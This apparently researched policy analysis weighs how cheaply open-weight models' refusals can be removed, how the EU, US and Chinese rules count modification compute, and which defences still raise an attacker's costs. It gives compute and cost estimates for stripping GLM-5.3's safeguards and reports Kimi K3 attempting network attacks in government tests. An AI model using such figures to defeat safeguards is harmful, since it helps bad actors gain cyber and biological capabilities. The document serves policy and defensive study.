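China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company that offers such a service to the public to write clear labeling rules, train its human labelers and check samples of their work. These requirements are meant to improve the developer's data, and the measures don't treat the cost of labeling as a barrier to misuse. The measures also don't apply to someone who develops a model without offering it to the public in China, which would exclude most people who retrain a downloaded model in private.

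### Laws that count computing

The European Union's AI Act requires a model's provider, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

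According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider too if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the person doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

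When a change to an ordinary model crosses the limit, the new provider has to document only the changes. But the new provider of a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

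The one-third rule comes from guidelines that the European Commission published on July 18, 2025, and is not binding law. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the underlying test as whether someone has significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, assessed case by case. On that wording, the Commission might be able to argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, even if it takes very little computing. But the Commission says it is exceptional for a modifier to become a provider and names the one-third limit as the specific trigger, so this argument would depart considerably from its stated approach.

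California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning they do later. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Counting later training closes one loophole for large companies, but a small actor's own training would never come near the threshold.

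New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered distillation, because a developer can use it to get much of an expensive model's ability without repeating the training. The act applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing, and to models distilled from them if the distillation took more than $5 million of computing. But $5 million is 50 times the largest budget considered here, so even this version would not have covered small actors. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

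The US federal government has relied more on access to models before release. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare describes a June executive order that calls for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Early access could give officials time to see how a little retraining changes a model, but the framework applies to the original developer, not to people who alter the weights afterward.

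| Policy | Cost of modification counted | Reliance on human data |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues' test of gpt-oss, August 2025 | Expertise, software, data collection and a seven-figure computing budget | Implied at most: "collect in-domain data" |
| OpenAI's governance framework, 2026 | None in its risk tiers | Absent from the tiers |
| Meta's framework, April 2026 | Money, computing, materials and laboratory access, all optional | Absent |
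| Meta's Code World Model report, May 2026 | Expertise | Absent |
| European Commission's guidelines, July 2025 | Computing, above a third of the original | Absent |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Computing, above 10²⁶ calculations in total | Absent |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Computing, in calculations and dollars | Absent |
| China's Interim Measures, August 2023 | None | Absent: labeling appears only as a matter of quality |

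The European rules require a new provider to document any data it adds, whether the data came from people or a model. None of these policies would need rewriting just because AI feedback had become cheaper than human labels.

### How far 600 chip-hours is from the limit

Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could remove GLM-5.3's refusals in about 600 chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, the total is

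600 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ calculations.

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or nearly 3,900 times as much. The table applies the same assumption to other projects.

| Training | Chip-hours | Calculations | How many times larger the limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals, experienced team | 600 | 9 × 10²⁰ | 3,900 |
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals, Anthropic's own attempt | 2,200 | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 1,050 |
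| One reinforcement learning run in OpenRSI | 20,864 | 3.0 × 10²² | 110 |
| Everything $100,000 can rent at $2.50 an hour | 40,000 | 5.8 × 10²² | 58 |
| DeepSeek's training of R1 and R1-Zero | 147,000 | 2.1 × 10²³ | 16 |

Reaching the limit would take about 2.3 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.8 million to $6.9 million at the rental prices used here. The lower limit would apply if GLM-5.3 did not count as a systemic-risk model and nobody could estimate how much computing its original training used, but even that limit would be about 39 times what the experienced team needed.

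A small group could cross that lower limit in other ways, since a third of 10²³ calculations takes about 23,000 chip-hours, which cost $58,000 to $69,000. A young company could therefore take on a provider's duties by spending most of its $100,000 budget improving a fairly weak model whose training compute was unknown, while someone who spent $1,200 removing the refusals from a much more dangerous model would not take on those duties.

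The one-third limit also looks high when the amount of computing used to train the original model is known. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, and turning it into R1 took about 5% as many. If an outside company had done that work, it would have produced one of the best-known reasoning models of 2025 while staying well below the limit.

An earlier draft of the guidelines set a much lower limit, around 3 × 10²¹ calculations according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. That is almost exactly what Anthropic's own attempt used, but the experienced team would have needed less than a third of it. A limit low enough to cover that team would also cover a lot of harmless fine-tuning, and a more skilled team might still stay under it.

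### What the limits were meant to catch

Training compute is useful for identifying companies that are building powerful new models because it's measurable, developers can estimate it before training starts, and it tends to rise with capability. The Commission deliberately set the modification limit high so that businesses could adapt existing models without taking on a provider's paperwork. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few current modifications would reach the limit. A $1,200 alteration therefore falls below it because of how the limit was designed.

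The EU AI Act relies mainly on the original developer to deal with misuse. Providers of systemic-risk models must run adversarial tests and reduce the risks they find, even if they publish the weights. The European Commission can also classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

Even a much lower limit would do little to stop criminals who alter a model in private, since they are unlikely to send documentation to a regulator. It would have more effect on people who publish altered models or sell access to them, because they have customers, accounts and sometimes a registered company.

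The amount of computing used to modify a model is still a poor measure of the effect on safety. Removing refusals from a more capable model exposes more harmful capabilities, however short the final training run. But for systemic-risk models whose original computing is known, the one-third rule lets an outsider use more computing before becoming a provider if the developer used more to build the model.

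### The case for comparing a model with its rivals

Many developers defend open releases by pointing to marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took this approach in a July 2024 report to the president. It recommended against restricting open weights at the time and advised the government to monitor the risks in case restrictions became necessary.

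On this view, a developer does not always need to know what it costs to alter a model. Suppose an attacker can already download a model and remove its refusals for $1,000. If another company publishes an equally capable model that costs the same to alter, the attacker gains almost nothing. Withholding the new model would deprive legitimate users of it, and the attacker could still use the old one.

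OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its closed models because the company would have few ways to intervene after the release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" but would not significantly advance the frontier. They retrained only gpt-oss, not the models they compared it with, so the comparison probably made it look more dangerous than it was.

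Open models also have benefits that a risk assessment can easily omit. Lambert and Xu argue in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that open models let students learn, give start-ups an alternative to expensive closed models, and let companies keep their data on their own machines. They add that American restrictions could push other countries toward Chinese models. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument about competition with China in an August 2026 essay, where he also objected to a handful of companies controlling powerful AI.

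Lambert and Xu are less convincing on security, where they argue that openness makes models safer because more people can find and fix problems. This works well for ordinary software, where a programmer can read the code and correct a mistake. Researchers can study open weights too, and their work has revealed a lot about how refusals fail. But they can't easily find a dangerous ability by reading billions of numbers, and releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies attackers have already saved.

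### Where the comparison goes wrong

Measuring only marginal risk can also miss a large change made up of small steps. Suppose ten models are released in turn, each scoring three points higher than the one before on a test of dangerous skills. Each developer could truthfully say that its release added only three points, yet the last model would be 27 points ahead of the first. A fixed reference point avoids this problem. In its governance framework, OpenAI assesses how much a model could help novices in biology relative to the tools available in 2021, even if other companies have released capable models since.

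The argument is also much weaker for a model that leads its rivals, because a comparison with weaker open-weight models cannot show that its release adds little. When CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September 2026, no equally capable open-weight model was available to make its release redundant. A similar problem may soon arise with Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's most advanced model on the market, since Fortune reports that Meta plans to publish its weights.

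Comparing models as released can also mislead, because developers train them to refuse different things. The comparison is more reliable when testers remove the refusals from every model before scoring, which now costs little compared with the original training.

Distributors and governments share responsibility with developers. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by all three could contribute to an attack. Most of the policies above concern the original developer, but a website that hosts an altered copy may do more than the developer to make it available to people who could not have made it themselves.

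The criticism that release policies underestimate how cheaply models can be modified is strongest for safeguards. OpenAI's assumption of a seven-figure budget was cautious for small actors who want to add skills, and the cost of training large models still limits what they can do. But even a hobbyist can download a copy that has been altered to remove refusals for free, so no budget considered here is a serious obstacle to getting one. A developer can avoid most of this error by assessing an open-weight model as if its refusals were already gone. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, and Meta's framework now calls for something similar, but in its Code World Model report Meta still treated a lack of expertise as a reason not to try.

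## Which measures still raise the cost?

Trained refusals never depended on labels being expensive, so cheaper labels have weakened them little. Other measures rely on things a small group may find harder to get than labels, such as knowledge the model lacks, rented chips, or a place to download an altered model. These measures are worth having only if they still make the work harder or more expensive for that group once software can score answers for almost nothing.

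### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training text before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. A self-improvement loop can't easily put the knowledge back. Suppose a model's training text never mentioned the year a town's library opened, and the model guesses at random among 200 plausible years. Eight attempts will include the right year only about 4% of the time, and even when they do, the loop can't tell which guess is right. A judge that doesn't know the year either can only pick one that sounds right, and a majority vote can only pick the most common guess. An answer key would identify the right year, but someone would have to look up the year to make the key.

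This reasoning is weaker for hacking, because a model that has read little about hacking can still learn it from automatic checks. Filtering should therefore remain more effective in biology.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on biology by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filter first let through any document with fewer than two words from a list that a Llama model had drawn up, which was about 92% of the pre-training text. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labeled, then judged the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. Machine labeling helps the developer here, since models did much of the sorting that people would once have done.

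The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When a filtered model had to judge each possible answer separately, it did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce its general knowledge. The researchers then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

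That further training took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. A student group with $10,000 could afford 100 times as much, so the result doesn't show that the cost of computing would stop a small actor. O'Brien and colleagues accept this and argue that good training text may be the real obstacle. The project that produced their test questions and biology documents cost more than $200,000. Gathering the documents alone probably cost less, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting suitable material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, where they call it "unclear" how much of an obstacle the data would be.

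If the 2025 claims were right, the need for human work would protect a model trained on filtered data in a way that it never protected refusals. The scarce work would be finding and understanding specialist material, which a cheap judge of answers does not replace.

A second study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), suggests that filtering works better on larger models. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size, but the strongest open-weight models are hundreds of times larger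 than any in the study, so applying the trend to them requires a large extrapolation.

Casper and colleagues report, however, that the filtering OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, a large released model, was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another didn't. Filtering also does little to reduce toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, probably because neither requires precise knowledge.

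### Putting the knowledge back

A user can also give a filtered model the missing information while using it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and attached to each one a summary of a research paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on these questions. Adding another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, lowered their scores. But no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and attached documents.

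The harm may be limited, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. But a novice may not know what to look for, and a model that knows the subject might search better than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody seems to have tested this in large models. In OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, browsing the web accounted for part of the model's gain in biology, which gives some reason for concern.

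Distillation is a more serious problem for the argument. A judge or teacher model that knows the subject can supply what the filter removed. A closed model may refuse to do this, but anyone can download an unfiltered open-weight model whose refusals somebody has already removed. An attacker with such a model would have little reason to teach a filtered one, because they could ask the unfiltered model directly. One developer's filter therefore adds little unless the developers of equally capable open-weight models filter too. Even then, people would keep their copies of older models, so filtering would help mostly by withholding knowledge that those models lack.

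### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, to limit hacking, Moonshot removed security-related material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, including from the tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when British and American government testers examined it, which gave Moonshot reason not to rely on refusals.

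Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts, on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, sets the results beside those of two other open-weight models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
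| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the reduction more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests, and notes that nobody set out to train the model to hack. Its hacking skill grew along with its programming ability. As with GLM-5.3, practice at long programming tasks probably carried over to hacking, and a filter that leaves programming intact can't remove that effect.

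The cuts also came late. Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so anything K3 had learned about security in pre-training was already in the weights. K3.1 Pro is therefore a weak test of the approach in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models never saw the material.

Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much training would restore the lost skill. Security exercises come with automatic checks, so a group could try without labelers, but it would need many chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at two bytes each would fill 70 H100s, which together would cost $175 to $210 an hour to rent. For a small actor, the size of the model is probably a bigger obstacle than the filter. Someone who wanted the skill could also avoid the retraining by downloading DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on Moonshot's test.

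### Safeguards built to survive retraining

Another approach leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model so that later training can't easily remove its safeguards. Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods and often report that they withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that in tests by other researchers, the best method held for only several hundred training steps (updates to the weights). An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat even a method that held for thousands of steps.

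In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. To exclude models that had become useless, they counted only those that kept at least 90% of their original score on a knowledge test. All 21 models, including five whose developers had trained them to resist alteration, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind. Smaller tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

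The training meant to protect the models sometimes did more damage than the attacks. One method lowered a Llama model's worst score by 0.12, but the protected model got only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. Two other methods left Llama models with 7% to 9% on the same test, and those models still regained most of their compliance with harmful requests after being altered.

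These methods may still help people who aren't trying to remove a model's safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning raised the unprotected Llama model's average score to 0.35, compared with 0.26 for a version with one of the protections. Another method held a Qwen model's score to 0.07 instead of 0.56 when only 2% of the training data was harmful and training was short. A company that lets customers fine-tune models on its own servers could enforce these limits on harmful data and training length, but nobody can enforce them on a downloaded model.

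The evidence for filtering over other safeguards comes partly from overlapping teams, since Stephen Casper helped write *TamperBench*, the review of open problems and *Deep Ignorance*. Separate work by Rathi and Radford also supports filtering, which resisted later training about ten times as well as a leading method for making models forget.

### What two weeks can buy

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks. Axios reports that selected security partners could test the model in controlled environments during that time. Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. Defenders can use a delay like this to find flaws in their own software and release fixes before attackers can run the model unobserved.

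Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. These discoveries make it plausible that early access is useful, but they don't show what the delay achieved, because Z.ai published the total on the day it announced the delay.

Finding a flaw also does not protect users until they receive the fix. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox exploited the wait between Mozilla publishing a fix and users receiving it. Two weeks would not have closed this gap, which reopened with each release. Rarely updated software would stay exposed for much longer.

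Moonshot's approach amounts to a longer delay. Maier reports that the company judged K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That gives defenders about six times as long to prepare as Z.ai's two-week delay did. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by several months, so defenders often have some warning even without a deliberate delay.

That warning is useful only if defenders can use the closed models. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on leading American models prevented them from helping. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws. Registering legitimate defenders quickly might improve security more than another two-week delay. A delay only makes attackers wait,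 whatever labels cost. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public.

Saxe doubts that slowing releases is worthwhile. He argues that stopping the spread of these abilities would take more cooperation between the United States and China than they have managed on other issues, and that restrictions mostly hold back defenders. He would rather use AI to fix the ordinary weaknesses attackers exploit, such as outdated software and accounts protected only by a password. Those repairs make attacks harder whichever model the attacker uses, but they depend on thousands of organizations doing work that many have put off for years.

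### Hosts, chip rental and copied answers

Websites that host models can remove altered copies, which matters most to people who could not make their own. Without free altered copies of GLM-5.3, even an experienced team would have to spend more than a hobbyist's $1,000 on computing to make one, but anyone who had saved a copy would pay nothing. Platforms also have trouble finding the copies they want to remove among the thousands of altered models online. Casper and colleagues describe tools that can tell from the weights whether one model descends from another, which could help platforms find copies posted under misleading names. Platforms would still have to decide which altered models to ban, since security testers use them too.

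Companies that rent out chips could check their customers' identities. A criminal might hesitate to give a real name, and the largest open-weight models need more chips than most individuals own. But removing GLM-5.3's refusals takes an experienced team about 600 chip-hours, which is little more than a day on the 19 chips needed to hold the model, and a customer renting that much looks like any other small company. Identity checks would not reveal what a customer was training, and inspecting the jobs would intrude on every legitimate customer. Identity checks would also miss people who use stolen accounts, foreign providers or a small model on their own graphics card.

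Developers of closed models can try to stop customers from training other models on their models' answers, mainly to hold back large competitors. The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable model, and Forkast mentions an earlier accusation by Anthropic that involved about 24,000 accounts. Copying on that scale leaves a pattern that a company can look for, but a small group that needs one answer to each of 1,000 prompts looks like an ordinary customer.

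A closed model's refusals may limit copying more effectively than detection does. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was much weaker than American models at exploiting flaws. If K3 was distilled from a closed model, as alleged, one possible reason is that a student model can't learn from answers its teacher refused to give. But a group can instead use an altered open-weight model as the teacher, and no company monitors that model's answers.

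Governments could also regulate developers. AsiaOne reports that in October China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding flaws. If the final rules covered published weights, they would apply to several of the strongest open-weight developers before release, while control is still possible. They could also keep useful security tools from defenders abroad.

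### Comparing the measures

The costs in the table are rough estimates for someone who does not already have a suitable altered model.

| Measure | Cost to a small actor | Burden on legitimate users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering biology before pre-training | Perhaps tens of thousands of dollars to assemble the missing material; little if an unfiltered model will do | Moderate: researchers lose some useful knowledge | Good on small models, mixed on large ones |
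| Filtering hacking after pre-training | Unknown; close to nothing while a stronger open model is available | Low to moderate: weaker help with security work | One company's comparison |
| Safeguards built to survive retraining | Tens of dollars on small models | Low to severe, depending on the method | Strong evidence that current methods fail |
| Two-week delay | Two weeks | Low | Plausible, with no measured benefit |
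| Removing altered models from platforms | About $1,500 to $6,600 for GLM-5.3 | Moderate: researchers and testers lose access too | Good on the cost, weak on enforcement |
| Customer checks on rented chips | The trouble of hiding an identity | Low for identity checks, high for inspecting jobs | Mostly reasoning from the small amount of computing involved |
| Limits on copying closed models | Little for 1,000 prompts | Low, unless they block honest research | Accusations about large companies, little about small ones |

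Filtering data before pre-training seems most likely to raise costs beyond what a hobbyist or student group could pay, and cheap labels do little to weaken it. A company can't add it cheaply to a model it has already built, because the filtering has to happen before the developer spends most of its training budget. For hacking, automatic checks can replace some of the missing knowledge, and programming skill carries over. None of these measures has yet been shown to impose a cost above $10,000 in that area.
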